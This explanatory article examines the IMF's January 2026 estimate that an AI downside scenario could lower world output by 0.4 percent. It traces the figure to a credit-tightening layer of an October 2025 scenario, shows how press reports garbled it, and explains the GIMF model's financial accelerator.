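# The IMF's January 2026 AI downside scenario and its estimate of a 0.4 percent loss in world output

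## What did the IMF say about AI in January 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in difficulty and publishes regular forecasts for the world economy. On 19 January 2026 it raised its forecast for world growth that year. In the same document it warned that growth had come to depend heavily on investment in technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and that disappointment with AI could harm the world economy. It estimated the potential loss at 0.4 percent of world output in 2026.

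The IMF had taken that figure from a scenario in its October 2025 report, in which the share prices of AI companies fall moderately while credit tightens across the economy. Within a day, news reports were wrongly presenting it as the loss from a fall in AI investment.

### Baselines, scenarios and percentage points

In January 2026, the IMF published a short update to the World Economic Outlook (WEO), its forecast report. It publishes full editions each April and October, and updates covering fewer countries each January and July, according to the moderator at the Brussels launch in *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026), an IMF transcript reposted by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics.

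Every edition centres on a baseline forecast, which IMF staff treat as their main case and which holds only under stated assumptions. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), staff assumed that the trade policies in force at the end of December 2025 would last, even tariff pauses due to expire, and that oil would average about $62 a barrel in 2026. When such assumptions fail, the IMF writes a new baseline. By October 2026, it assumed that oil would average $96 and forecast growth of 3.1 percent for the year, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

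In a scenario, economists suppose that something goes wrong (or unexpectedly right) and use a model to estimate how far output would move from its baseline path. They call that gap the deviation from baseline. They are not predicting that the shock will happen. The IMF's forecast in January 2026 was growth of 3.3 percent, and the 0.4 percent loss was its estimate of how far world output would fall below the baseline if the AI downside scenario happened.

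The IMF used its units loosely, and the 0.4 percent is most sensibly read as the amount by which the level of output in 2026 falls below the baseline. Read literally, a statement that growth declines "by 0.4 percent" would mean that growth slips from 3.3 percent to 3.29 percent, which is too small a change to warrant a warning. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a fall in growth from 3.3 to 2.9 percent is a decline of 0.4 percentage points, or about 12 percent in relative terms.

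If world output in 2025 is set at 100, baseline output in 2026 is 103.3. A 0.4 percent loss lowers that to about 102.9, or growth of 2.9 percent. In the first year of a shock, a 0.4 percent loss of output therefore lowers growth by about 0.4 percentage points. But if output were still 0.4 percent below baseline in 2027, growth that year would match the baseline, although the lost output would still be missing.

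### A forecast resting on a few sectors

In its January baseline, the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow 3.3 percent in 2026, the same as its estimate for 2025, and 3.2 percent in 2027. The 2026 forecast was 0.2 percentage points higher than October's. These world figures weight countries by purchasing power, which adjusts for differences in price levels. At market exchange rates, which give the United States more weight, the 2026 forecast was 2.8 percent. The IMF expected the US economy to grow 2.4 percent in 2026, up 0.3 points from October's forecast, and 2.0 percent in 2027. IMF staff attributed the US upgrade to a strong third quarter of 2025 and a rebound from the federal government shutdown, though technology investment had contributed to that quarter's growth.

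Headline growth was steady, with tariffs and trade uncertainty holding activity back while technology investment, government spending, lower interest rates and easy credit supported it. Companies had also proved good at working around the tariffs. The IMF worried that the support came from so few sources. It estimated that technology investment and spending added about 0.3 percentage points to average annualised US growth over the first three quarters of 2025. The technology boom also lifted Asian exports of semiconductors and other equipment, while trade in other goods was losing momentum. Growth elsewhere was uneven. In the third quarter, Japan's economy shrank at an annualised rate of 2.3 percent and Germany's did not grow. In the stock market, seven large US technology companies, known as the Magnificent 7, pulled further ahead of the rest of the S&P 500.

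Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, wrote in an IMF blog post the same morning that IT investment had reached its highest share of US output since 2001. (In Brussels Gourinchas called the share an all-time high, which does not quite match the blog post.) They judged the potential overvaluation of US shares to be about half that of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, partly because companies' earnings were now stronger relative to their share prices. They were more worried about financing, because firms were borrowing more to pay for new equipment. If advanced processors need frequent replacement, the upgrades will squeeze profits and require still more debt.

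A Bloomberg reporter asked what signs of a bursting bubble the IMF was watching for. Gourinchas answered that companies' planned investment far exceeded their cash flow, so they would need outside money, some of it debt. He named rising leverage, opaque financing and who would bear the losses in a correction as things to watch, according to the IMF transcript. The Update also describes a concern about circular deals, in which large AI companies invest in one another while securing future orders. Such deals make it hard to tell who owns what and how much it is worth.

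The IMF's 3.3 percent baseline forecast already included some cooling of the AI boom. The IMF expected high-tech sectors to lose momentum in 2026 and 2027 while still offsetting some of the weakness elsewhere, and its warning was about a worse outcome than that.

### From disappointment to weaker spending

Companies are investing, and shareholders are paying high prices, because they expect AI to make the economy more productive. The IMF said that if the gains are smaller than hoped, real investment (spending on equipment, buildings and software rather than financial assets) could drop sharply in the technology sector, and companies in other industries could spend less on adopting AI. Share prices could also fall and stay down for some time, because a few technology firms had driven much of their rise.

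Equipment that nobody needs, or that suits the wrong purpose, then goes out of date quickly. Capital and workers have to move to other uses, which is costly, and fewer new businesses replace old ones. Households that own shares become poorer and spend less, which economists call a wealth effect.

Countries that specialise in exporting technology goods would be hit directly by lost orders. The shock would reach the rest of the world through financial conditions, meaning how cheap and available funding is. Economists judge these conditions from interest rates, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, and asset prices. Alarm in one large market can make lenders more cautious everywhere, including in countries with little technology industry.

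The IMF then called the effect on growth "highly uncertain" and said it would depend on how financial conditions react. "As a reference", it cited a scenario in the October 2025 WEO that includes "a moderate correction in AI stock valuations" and in which "global growth declines by 0.4 percent in 2026 relative to baseline".

The last sentence of the IMF's paragraph, which gives the 0.4 percent figure, describes a different shock from the rest of the paragraph. The earlier sentences describe disappointing productivity, followed by a sharp fall in real investment, scrapped equipment and lost exports. The last sentence mentions share prices and credit. Investment may well fall in the scenario because credit becomes more expensive, but that is quite different from a collapse in data-centre building because AI has failed to meet buyers' expectations. The IMF offered 0.4 percent as a point of comparison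 for a risk it had not measured, and only the words "as a reference" would alert a hurried reader to this.

The IMF also said that if businesses adopt AI quickly, world growth could be as much as 0.3 percentage points higher in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points higher per year in the medium term.

### One number, three wordings

The IMF gave the 0.4 percent figure three times that morning, describing the scenario slightly differently each time. In the Update, AI shares fall "as part of a general tightening of financial conditions". Adrian and Gourinchas wrote in the IMF blog post of a correction in AI shares "with a tightening of financial conditions", and in Brussels Gourinchas spoke of a correction "coupled with tighter financial conditions". Each version puts slightly more emphasis on AI shares and makes the general tightening seem more like something that accompanies their fall. The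 difference is small, but it matters for working out how much of the 0.4 percent is due to AI.

The sources also differ on what falls by 0.4 percent. In both written texts, it is "growth", while Gourinchas said that the shock "could reduce global output by 0.4 percent in 2026". His wording is clearer, for the arithmetic reasons given above. The IMF seems to have treated the terms as interchangeable, since it also gave the 0.3 gain in two ways, as "percentage points" of growth in the Update and as "percent" of activity or output in the blog post and the speech.

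In all three versions, the IMF made clear that the estimate was not new. The two written texts cite the October 2025 report, and Gourinchas said "we have previously shown". The IMF did not spell out in any of them that the estimate was a deviation from the October baseline, which had the world economy growing by 3.1 percent in 2026, while the January baseline was 3.3 percent. Reusing the estimate is reasonable for a small shock, but it assumes that the economy would respond in January just as it would have in October, after a quarter in which, according to the IMF, technology shares had pulled further ahead of other shares.

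The blog post is the most helpful of the three on what the 0.4 percent leaves out. After giving the figure, Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that the consequences could be far-reaching if technology investment "declines more sharply". If productivity gains were also weaker and share prices fell more, losses "could increase further", especially in technology-heavy regions such as the United States and Asia. Losses from a deep cut in AI investment would therefore be in addition to the 0.4 percent. In Brussels, Gourinchas also followed the figure with reasons why a correction could spread widely, including the debts of unlisted AI firms.

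He also cited two other estimates from the October report. Higher tariffs, with supply-chain disruption and some retaliation, would lower world output in 2026 by about 0.3 percent, as would a loss of confidence in central banks, including the US Federal Reserve. The estimated loss from the AI and credit shock was slightly larger than either of these.

### How the press reported the figure

Much of this disappeared on the way into the news. Yoon (2026), in *IMF warns global economy could be shaken if AI boom falters*, relayed a Financial Times story to readers of South Korea's Financial News. In Yoon's version, a decline in AI investment together with a fall in IT shares could drag the world economy down by 0.4 percentage points. The general tightening of credit is gone, a drop in investment has taken its place, and nothing indicates that the estimate dates from October. (The article also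 gives the US growth forecast as 2.6 percent, when it was 2.4.)

Gulf News also combined two separate passages of the blog post. In *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.3% on AI surge*, Dayanand wrote that growth could fall by 0.4 percent from baseline if investors lose confidence and "technology spending slows", especially in economies like the United States and Asia. Adrian and Gourinchas had mentioned the technology-heavy regions when describing losses beyond the 0.4 percent.

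Other outlets mentioned share prices but left out credit conditions. The Nation Thailand, in *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (2026), reported that a "moderate" equity correction could reduce world growth to 2.9 percent. The IMF did not give that growth rate when it described the scenario. Subtracting 0.4 from the January baseline gives 2.9, but the IMF had measured the shock against the October baseline, which gives 2.7. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, attributed the figure to an analysis "released alongside the outlook update". That phrase has some basis, because the blog post containing the number came out alongside the Update, but it leaves readers believing that the IMF had just done the calculation.

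Di Donfrancesco's *IMF*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, stayed closer to the original. It followed the steps of the warning in order, kept the words "highly uncertain", and tied the 0.4 percent to a moderate downside scenario for AI shares, but again left out its date. Some reports repeated the warning but gave no estimate, including *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* (2026), on the Philippine site Inquirer, and PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*.

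Only one of the six reports that gave the number also gave its source. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press, in *IMF Raises 2026 Global Growth Forecast to 3.3 Pct* (2026), cited "an estimate shown in the October 2025 report". But Jiji described the trigger as a slowdown in investment or a fall in AI-related shares, implying that either would be enough to cause the loss, and did not mention credit.

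## Where does the 0.4 figure come from?

The figure comes from Box 1.2 of the October 2025 WEO, a risk assessment by IMF economists Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo, although the box does not itself give a 0.4 percent loss from AI. In the box, the IMF (2025) modelled five bad developments that together lower world output in 2026 by 1.2 percent. One is a two-year tightening of credit for companies, accompanied by a small fall in US share prices. AI shares account for part of that fall.

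The 0.4 percent is almost certainly the effect of this credit shock. But the IMF published only the combined effect of the shock and a rise in government borrowing costs, so readers have to separate the two themselves.

### Five shocks, added one at a time

After estimating probability bands around the baseline, the economists used the Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model (GIMF) to simulate scenarios. This version of the model divides the world into ten regions, including the United States, China and the euro area. Scenario A lowers world output and Scenario B raises it.

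Each scenario consists of layers, which are groups of related shocks. The economists add the layers one at a time and report how much further each one moves output from the baseline. The IMF can therefore quote the effect of a single layer separately, as it seems to have done in January.

These are the five layers of Scenario A, with the main settings and the results for 2026:

| Layer | What the IMF assumed | World output in 2026, relative to baseline |
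|---|---|---|
| Higher tariffs and supply-chain disruption | US tariffs permanently higher, by 10 percentage points on average; productivity in trade-heavy sectors down 1 percent in 2026 and 2027 | −0.3 percent |
| Higher inflation expectations | Expected inflation one year ahead up by about 25 to 60 basis points in most countries, in 2026 and 2027 | −0.3 percent |
| Higher sovereign yields | Term premiums up 100 basis points for ten years, except in China; safe real interest rate up gradually and permanently, by as much as 50 basis points | −0.6 percent, together with tighter financial conditions |
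| Tighter global financial conditions | Corporate spreads up 50 basis points in advanced economies and China and 100 in other emerging markets; a modest fall in US share prices; both for two years | Included in the −0.6 percent |
| Lower global demand for US assets | Expected returns on US assets up by as much as 80 basis points, for 20 years | Small; no world figure given |
| All five | | −1.2 percent |

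A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. Sovereign yields are the interest rates at which governments borrow. The term premium is the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term rather than short-term debt, and the corporate spread is the extra interest companies pay over the yield on safe government debt. If a company borrows at 6 percent when the safe yield is 4 percent, its spread is 200 basis points. In Scenario A, that company would pay 6.5 percent if it were in an advanced economy and the safe yield did not change.

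The IMF talked most about the tariff layer when the report came out. This layer raises US tariffs on Chinese goods by close to 30 percentage points, and those on goods from emerging Asia, the euro area and Japan by about 10. The loss grows until 2028, and half a percent of world output is lost permanently. The October box states that other countries do not retaliate, which contradicts the IMF transcript of Gourinchas's remarks in Brussels.

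In the inflation layer, people come to expect higher inflation, partly because they doubt the independence of central banks. Central banks respond by raising interest rates. Prices also adjust faster than wages, so households can afford less. This layer alone lowers US output by about 0.4 percent in 2026. That loss is unrelated to AI, but a reader searching the box for 0.4 could easily mistake it for the figure quoted in January.

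Two of the layers raise borrowing costs. In one, sovereign yields rise because investors doubt that the world can absorb so much public debt. In the other, the economists added tighter financial conditions to amplify the other shocks. Companies everywhere pay more to borrow, and US share prices fall modestly, "reflecting in part a correction of AI stock valuations". This is the only mention of AI in Scenario A.

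When foreign investors want fewer US assets, the United States has to offer higher returns to attract them. US output falls somewhat, but euro-area output rises a little as money moves there and interest rates fall. The other layers already add up to 1.2 percent, so these effects roughly cancel for the world as a whole. Because every figure is rounded to one decimal place, the true effect on world output could be a small loss or a small gain.

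### Splitting the 0.6 percent

On the most literal reading, the scenario the IMF cited in January is Scenario A. Scenario A lowers world output by 1.2 percent, three times the IMF's figure, so the 0.4 percent can only be part of that loss.

The published parts are 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and near zero, and no combination of them comes to 0.4. The 0.4 could instead be part of the 0.6, which combines sovereign yields and financial conditions. The economists described these as separate layers, each with its own settings, and merged them only when presenting the results. Only the financial layer includes a fall in AI shares, and only that layer fits the January wording about a "general tightening of financial conditions". If it accounts for 0.4 percent, higher sovereign yields account for the remaining 0.2.

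Gourinchas's two other estimates in Brussels, 0.3 percent each for higher tariffs and weaker central bank credibility, fit this reading. The tariff estimate matches the tariff layer. He described the credibility loss as the result of higher inflation expectations and lower demand for US assets. Those are two layers of Scenario A, and in the box they lower world output by 0.3 percent and almost nothing, respectively. With the 0.4 percent for AI shares and credit, his estimates add up to 1.0 percent. The whole scenario lowers output by 1.2 percent, which again leaves 0.2 percent for sovereign yields, the only layer he did not mention.

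This is weaker confirmation than it may look, because the remainder of 0.2 follows from the same October simulation both times. The press conference does show that by January the IMF had split Scenario A into parts and was presenting them as separate risks, each with its own cause.

The split also fits the timing of the shocks. Companies face the full rise in spreads in 2026, whereas part of the sovereign shock, the rise in the safe interest rate, arrives gradually, so the credit shock should do more of the damage in the first year. The sovereign shock should do more in the long run. The merged layer leaves world output permanently lower by about 1.5 percent, and the IMF's "long term" means at least 50 years ahead. A two-year credit squeeze is unlikely to explain much of a loss that lasts that long, so most of the 1.5 percent probably comes from higher sovereign yields, and it would be a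 mistake to quote the figure as the long-run loss from an AI correction.

Rounding makes the share due to sovereign yields imprecise. A published 0.6 could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, and a published 0.4 anything from 0.35 to 0.45, so the share could be between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. The order of the layers is a second source of imprecision, because the October results show what each layer adds to the ones before it. A credit squeeze could do slightly more or less damage on its own than on top of tariffs and rising inflation expectations, for instance because central banks fighting inflation are less free to cut interest rates. The January figure could be the effect of the financial layer alone or its effect when added to the others.

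Neither the October box nor the January documents give the split, so it is an inference that the 0.4 percent is the effect of the financial layer. The inference is strong because the January wording matches only that layer and the arithmetic makes other explanations unlikely.

### How much of it is about AI?

If the inference is right, the 0.4 percent is the output lost when credit becomes more expensive for companies worldwide and US shares fall a little. The IMF's report from a year earlier suggests that AI shares may not account for much of that loss.

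In October 2024 the IMF (2024) published a similar downside scenario, also with a layer for global financial conditions. In that layer, corporate borrowing costs rose by 50 basis points in advanced economies and China and by 100 in other emerging markets, and the tightening lasted two years. The IMF used the same settings in October 2025, but the 2024 layer did not include a correction in AI shares. The IMF attributed the 2024 tightening to the scenario's damage to the world economy and trade, slightly tighter US monetary policy, and worries about government debt.

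By October 2025, the IMF had moved most of the debt worries into a separate layer of the scenario and made them more severe. The assumed rise in the term premium went from 40 basis points in the United States and 25 in the euro area in 2024 to 100 almost everywhere a year later. The IMF left the corporate spreads unchanged and added the modest fall in US share prices. The 50 and 100 basis points for corporate spreads therefore seem to be a standard setting for a moderate credit squeeze, rather than an estimate of how lenders would react to disappointment with AI.

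That leaves the fall in share prices as the only part of the 0.4 percent with a stated link to AI, and the IMF attributed even that fall to AI only "in part". It also didn't say how large the fall would be. The January documents describe a "moderate correction in AI stock valuations", while the October box describes a "modest decline" in US share prices generally. Both can be true, because a moderate fall in the share prices of a few very large companies can produce a modest fall in the whole market. But without a percentage for either, no one outside the IMF can tell how much of the 0.4 percent comes from share prices and how much from the cost of borrowing.

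The distribution of the losses also suggests that credit conditions drive them. In the merged layer, emerging markets other than China lose the most at first, because their corporate spreads widen by twice as much. Losses in the United States and the euro area are close to the world average, and China loses less because its term premiums do not rise. By contrast, a collapse of the AI boom would presumably hit the United States and Asia hardest, as Adrian and Gourinchas suggested in the IMF's January blog post, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026).

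Scenario A also has no separate cut to AI investment, meaning spending on data centres, chips, servers, software and the power equipment they need. World investment falls by 3 percent in 2026 in the merged layer because borrowing costs more, and the IMF did not single out any sector. The scenario does not include disappointing productivity from AI either. Productivity drops only in the tariff layer, where broken supply chains make trade-heavy industries less efficient for two years.

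Reusing the layer in this way is legitimate up to a point. Companies that have to pay 50 basis points more to borrow will cut back in much the same way whether the original cause was a tariff or a chip maker's bad earnings report. If disappointment with AI did tighten credit by that amount everywhere, 0.4 percent would be a sensible estimate of the damage done through credit. But that condition is doubtful, because Bebee, Muir and Portillo assumed the tightening would accompany tariffs, inflation and debt trouble, and neither they nor the IMF in January showed that a moderate fall in AI shares would be enough to cause it without them.

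The IMF did not present the layer as an estimate of AI risk when it first published it. In *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces*, Gourinchas (2025) listed the AI boom first among four further risks and warned that a market repricing could hurt wealth and consumption. He gave a figure for higher tariffs but none for AI. The same is true of the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025), which summarizes that day's launch. In the October report, the IMF wrote that an AI bust could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity, but its paragraph on this "repricing of new technologies" has no estimate of lost output either. Three months later, the IMF gave a number for this risk, taken from a scenario in which US shares fall only modestly.

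### From lower output to slower growth

The October results are deviations in the level of output. Converting them to growth rates also requires the baseline growth rate and the previous year's deviation.

The first year is easy. The financial layer starts in 2026, so output in 2025 is the same with or without it. If baseline growth is *g* and output falls short of the baseline by a fraction *d*, growth in the scenario is

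(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) − 1.

Lowering the level of output by 0.4 percent gives 2026 growth of 2.89 percent with January's baseline and 2.69 percent with October's. Subtracting 0.4 from the growth rate instead is off by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the IMF's loose use of "growth" and "output" barely changes the figure for 2026.

From the second year on, the effect on growth differs from the effect on output. A footnote to the IMF's 2024 scenarios gives the rule of thumb that the effect on growth equals the effect on output minus the previous year's effect on output. If output is 0.4 percent below baseline in 2026 and 0.5 percent below in 2027, growth in 2027 is only 0.1 percentage points lower than in the baseline, even though the output gap has widened. If the gap instead shrinks to 0.1 percent in 2027, growth that year is 0.3 points higher than in the baseline, although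 output is still below it.

The growth figure for 2026 can therefore make the shock look briefer than it is. The credit squeeze lasts two years, so output would probably be below baseline in 2027 as well. The IMF has not given a 2027 figure for the financial layer, but it did report that output under Scenario A as a whole falls further below baseline in the second year. If tighter credit reduced output by 0.4 percent in both years, the total loss by the end of 2027 would be 0.8 percent of one year's output.

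### An October result in a January forecast

The October estimate still works with January's higher growth forecast because the IMF expressed the loss as a percentage of output, and 0.4 percent of a slightly larger economy is almost the same amount. If output in 2025 is set at 100, the loss is 0.412 with October's forecast and 0.413 with January's.

It could matter whether the economy had become more fragile between October and January. In some respects it had hardly changed. The IMF put the average US tariff at 18.5 percent in January, compared with 18.7 percent in October, and judged that financial conditions overall had "changed little or tightened only moderately". The technology sector had changed more. Shares in its largest companies had risen further relative to other shares, some AI firms had taken on a lot of debt, and the cost of insuring some of that debt against default had risen.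 The same percentage fall in share prices destroys more wealth when prices start higher, and a rise in borrowing costs hurts firms more when they owe more.

Both changes suggest that a new simulation in January would have given a somewhat larger loss. It is hard to say how much larger, and a small difference might not show up in a figure rounded to one decimal place. It would also have helped if the IMF had mentioned that its economists designed the financial layer to make other shocks worse.

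The timing of the shock matters more. In the scenario, borrowing costs are already higher in 2026, and the 0.4 percent is the loss for that whole year. The IMF could carry the estimate over unchanged in January because almost all of the year still lay ahead. If a correction began in the autumn, nearly all of the lost output would fall in 2027, and the effect on 2026 growth would be well below 0.4 points even if the shock were just as large. The figure therefore became less useful as the year went on.

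### Why the 0.3 percent gain is not the opposite case

January's loss of 0.4 percent and gain of 0.3 percent come from separate scenarios about different AI events, so they are not two possible outcomes of the same event.

The gain comes from Scenario B, in which countries remove the tariffs imposed since January 2025, uncertainty about trade policy falls sharply, and AI is moderately more beneficial than the baseline assumes. Together these changes raise world output by about 1 percent in 2026, and AI contributes about 0.3 percentage points of that.

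The AI layer has two parts. First, several countries, above all the United States and China, invest modestly more in AI-specific capital, such as computing equipment and software. Second, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises by about 0.8 percent worldwide over ten years as AI spreads through the wider economy. The economists placed this at the lower end of existing estimates. They assigned larger productivity gains to countries that could benefit more from automation and are better prepared to adopt AI.

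So the AI layer in Scenario B is entirely about AI, while the financial layer in Scenario A is about credit, with AI as one reason for a fall in share prices. The opposite of the gain would be a drop in AI investment and slower productivity growth than in the baseline, and Scenario A includes neither. The opposite of the loss would be cheaper credit for companies around the world and a modest rise in US shares, which are not among Scenario B's shocks. China also manages its exchange rate against the dollar in Scenario A but lets it adjust freely in Scenario B.

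The two effects also differ in timing. The credit squeeze ends after two years, when the benefits of AI have barely begun. Those benefits keep growing as productivity rises, and in the long run the AI layer adds 1.4 percentage points to the level of world output, nearly five times its effect in 2026. Comparing the two numbers for 2026 therefore means comparing the credit shock at full strength with the AI gain near its start.

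Productivity can explain only a small part of the 0.3 percent. The economists described the spread of AI as gradual, and a rise of 0.8 percent spread evenly over ten years comes to 0.08 percent a year. Most of the gain in 2026 must come from higher spending. World investment rises by an additional 1.5 percent over 2026 and 2027, as companies buy AI equipment and prepare for a more productive economy. In January, however, Gourinchas presented the 0.3 percent as what would happen if AI's productivity gains materialised, and Jiji Press reported a boost to growth "through productivity gains". Readers came away thinking that the gain was about productivity, although most of it was probably investment. They also thought that the loss was about AI investment, which the IMF had not cut.

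The good and bad outcomes could also happen together. Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that AI firms might not earn enough to justify their share prices. That could happen even if AI made the economy more productive, for example if competition forced the firms to sell it cheaply and their customers got the benefits. World output would then gain from AI and lose from the fall in share prices in the same year. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.4 therefore doesn't show that the risks nearly balance. The IMF attached no probability to either outcome.

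The only 0.4 percent figure that the October report gives for AI's effect on world output is a gain. In the foreword, which Gourinchas signed, the IMF stated that AI could add 0.4 percent to world output "in the near term" by raising productivity. The box has 0.3 percent for 2026. Gourinchas did not explain the difference, but the foreword may refer to a slightly longer period, since the gain grows over time. This figure has no connection with the 0.4 percent loss that he quoted three months later, by which time the IMF had gone back to 0.3 percent for the gain.

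The longer-term figures are just as easy to confuse. In January, the IMF estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to growth each year, depending on how fast companies adopt it and how well countries prepare. The 0.8 percent in Scenario B is the total productivity gain after a decade, while growth that is 0.8 points faster every year would leave output about 8 percent higher after ten years. October's AI layer, which adds 0.08 percent to productivity a year, is near the bottom of the January range.

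## How does the IMF's model turn tighter credit into lost output?

In the IMF's model, tighter credit lowers output mainly because companies invest less. When lenders charge more, companies find it harder to justify buying new equipment, and the equipment they already own loses value. That makes them riskier borrowers, so lenders charge them even more. Lower investment then reduces employment and wages, while central banks limit the damage by cutting interest rates.

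Older simulations with the same model provide a rough check on the 0.4 percent estimate. They suggest that a 50 basis point rise in corporate spreads could cause a loss of about that size even if share prices did not fall.

### Regions, households and companies

GIMF is a general equilibrium model, which means it solves for prices, wages, interest rates and spending together, so a change in one market affects all the others. *The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF)*, by Laxton, Mursula and colleagues (2010), sets out its theoretical structure. The number of regions in the model varies with the question. *Getting to Know GIMF*, by Anderson, Hunt and colleagues (2013), used five to show how the model responds to a wide range of shocks, and the October 2025 scenarios used ten.

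The model has two kinds of household. *No Business Taxation Without Model Representation* (Carton, Fernandez-Corugedo and Hunt, 2017), a paper that adds business taxes to GIMF, describes both. Some households can save and borrow. They plan 20 years ahead and base their spending on their financial wealth and what their expected future income is worth today. Others have no savings or access to credit, so they spend everything they earn after tax. If take-home pay falls by $100, a household without savings immediately cuts its spending by $100, while one with savings cuts by much less because it can draw on them.

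Because households in GIMF have a 20-year planning horizon, government borrowing can support spending to some extent. They spend part of a tax cut funded by borrowing, since some of the higher taxes that will eventually pay for it fall beyond that horizon. Households with an infinite horizon would save the whole tax cut to cover those taxes.

Companies make goods and services, some of which can be traded abroad. They adjust prices slowly, and changing their workforce or investment quickly is expensive. Their profits do not cover all their investment, so they borrow the rest from banks, which fund the loans with households' deposits.

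The model links regions closely through trade, with separate flows of goods between each pair of regions and exchange rates between their currencies. Financial links are much weaker. Dollar bonds are the only assets that cross borders, so all companies have domestic owners.

In its model for October's downside scenario, the IMF let central banks respond to events and let exchange rates float in most regions, though not in China. It also let automatic stabilisers work, so that tax receipts fell and benefits rose in a downturn without a new government decision. Since April 2025, the economists had also changed the model so that tariffs and exchange rates affected prices more strongly.

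### Why weaker companies pay more to borrow

GIMF includes a financial accelerator, a mechanism that the economists Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out in 1999. In its simplest form, a company's borrowing rate is

*i* = *r* + *f*(*qK* / *N*)

Here *i* is the rate the company pays and *r* is the safe interest rate. The company owns *K* units of capital, such as machines and buildings, each with a market price of *q*, so *qK* is the value of its assets. *N* is its net worth, or *qK* minus its debt *B*. The function *f* gives the premium over the safe rate, and it rises with the ratio of assets to net worth.

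The premium exists because banks cannot see how a borrower is doing without paying to find out. Each company in the model has good or bad luck, which multiplies the return on its capital. If *ω* stands for that luck, with an average of 1, and taxes are left aside, a company fails when

*ω* < (1 + *i*)*B* / (*R* × *qK*)

where *R* is the average gross return on capital, including what the capital is still worth at the end of the year. If a company owes $100 million at 5 percent and has assets of $200 million with an average gross return of 1.1, the threshold is 105/220, or about 0.48. It fails if its capital returns less than 48 percent of the average. With more debt or less valuable assets, the threshold is higher and failure is more likely.

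When a company fails, the bank takes what is left but loses part of it to bankruptcy costs. Banks charge every borrower the premium to cover their losses on those that fail. Carton and colleagues put bankruptcy costs at more than a third of what the bank seizes. They also set the model so that 8 percent of companies fail each year, companies' debt equals their net worth, and the premium is normally 2.5 percentage points.

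To see how the accelerator works, suppose the company's assets fall 5 percent, from $200 million to $190 million. It still owes $100 million, so its net worth falls 10 percent, from $100 million to $90 million. The ratio of assets to net worth rises from 2 to 2.11, and debt rises from 100 to 111 percent of net worth.

An IMF simulation gives an idea of how much the premium would rise. Benes, Kamenik and colleagues (2009), in *The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model*, a set of slides by IMF staff, raised the corporate spread in the United States by 25 basis points. Debt rose from 100 to 102.5 percent of net worth, the premium rose by about 14 basis points, and investment fell by roughly 1 percent. (Two of the slides describe the premium as inversely related to debt, but in the simulation they rise together.)

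That works out at between 5 and 6 basis points for each percentage point of debt relative to net worth. The company in the example would pay about 60 basis points more, raising its premium from 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points. In the simulation, a total increase of about 39 basis points (the original 25 plus the 14) went with a 1 percent fall in investment. At that ratio, the company would cut its investment by about 1.5 percent, for example from $20 million to $19.7 million.

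When many companies do this, demand for machines falls, and so does their price *q*. Net worth then falls again, and the premium rises a little more. Each round is normally smaller than the last, so the process settles. According to Carton, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Transition and Pension Reforms*, the premium climbs steeply after a large loss of net worth. The straight-line arithmetic used here is therefore reasonable only for small changes.

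### Following a 50 basis point rise in spreads

A 50 basis point rise in the spread increases the cost of capital by less than 50 basis points, because companies finance only part of their investment with debt. If a company borrows half the cost of a $100 million factory, it pays an extra $250,000 a year in interest. Its average cost of capital rises by 25 basis points, provided its owners don't ask for a higher return too. After that increase, factories that were only just worth building are no longer worth the investment.

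The accelerator may raise companies' borrowing costs by more than the 50 basis points in the October scenario. The IMF wrote only that spreads "increase" by that amount, which could mean the initial rise or the total including the accelerator's effect. If it is the initial rise, the proportions in the 2009 slides imply that companies would end up paying nearly 80 basis points more.

The Bank of Finland's *Global integrated monetary and fiscal model* (2013) gives the clearest published account of the next steps. In its simulation, investors in the euro area become more cautious and the premium on corporate bonds jumps by 2 percentage points. Companies invest less, so output falls and they need fewer workers. Wages and dividends also fall, so households have less to spend. Higher real interest rates (rates after allowing for inflation) also give households that can save a reason to put off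 spending.

Imports shrink because households and companies buy less of everything. Inflation also falls, because lower wages reduce production costs and companies gradually pass some of the saving on to customers.

In the Bank of Finland's simulation, trade reduces the loss of output. The euro weakens, which makes European goods cheaper abroad, and demand from other regions holds up. The world as a whole does not get this benefit in the October scenario, where spreads rise in all regions at once, because one region's currency can weaken only if another's strengthens, and lower imports in one region mean lower exports in another.

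### How large is the loss, and when does it come?

Most of the loss in the first year comes from investment. In the IMF's October scenario, which combined higher government borrowing costs with tighter credit, world investment fell by 3 percent in 2026 and output by 0.6 percent. Investment makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so a 3 percent fall would by itself lower output by about 0.75 percent, more than the IMF's total. Either other spending was slightly higher than in the baseline, or the IMF uses a narrower measure of investment, perhaps one that excludes public investment. In both cases, consumption can have contributed very little to the loss.

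In both the October layer and earlier work with the model, a 1 percent change in investment goes with a change in output of about 0.2 percent. In the earlier work, Carton and colleagues simulated two-year cuts in US business taxes. On average over the two years, cutting the tax on returns to capital raised private investment by 1.58 percent and output by 0.30 percent, while cutting the corporate income tax raised them by 0.62 and 0.12 percent.

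This makes it possible to estimate the effect of the credit squeeze separately. In the 2009 slides, a 25 basis point rise in the spread reduced US investment by about 1 percent, so a 50 basis point rise would reduce it by about 2 percent. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an output loss of 0.4 percent, the same as the IMF's figure.

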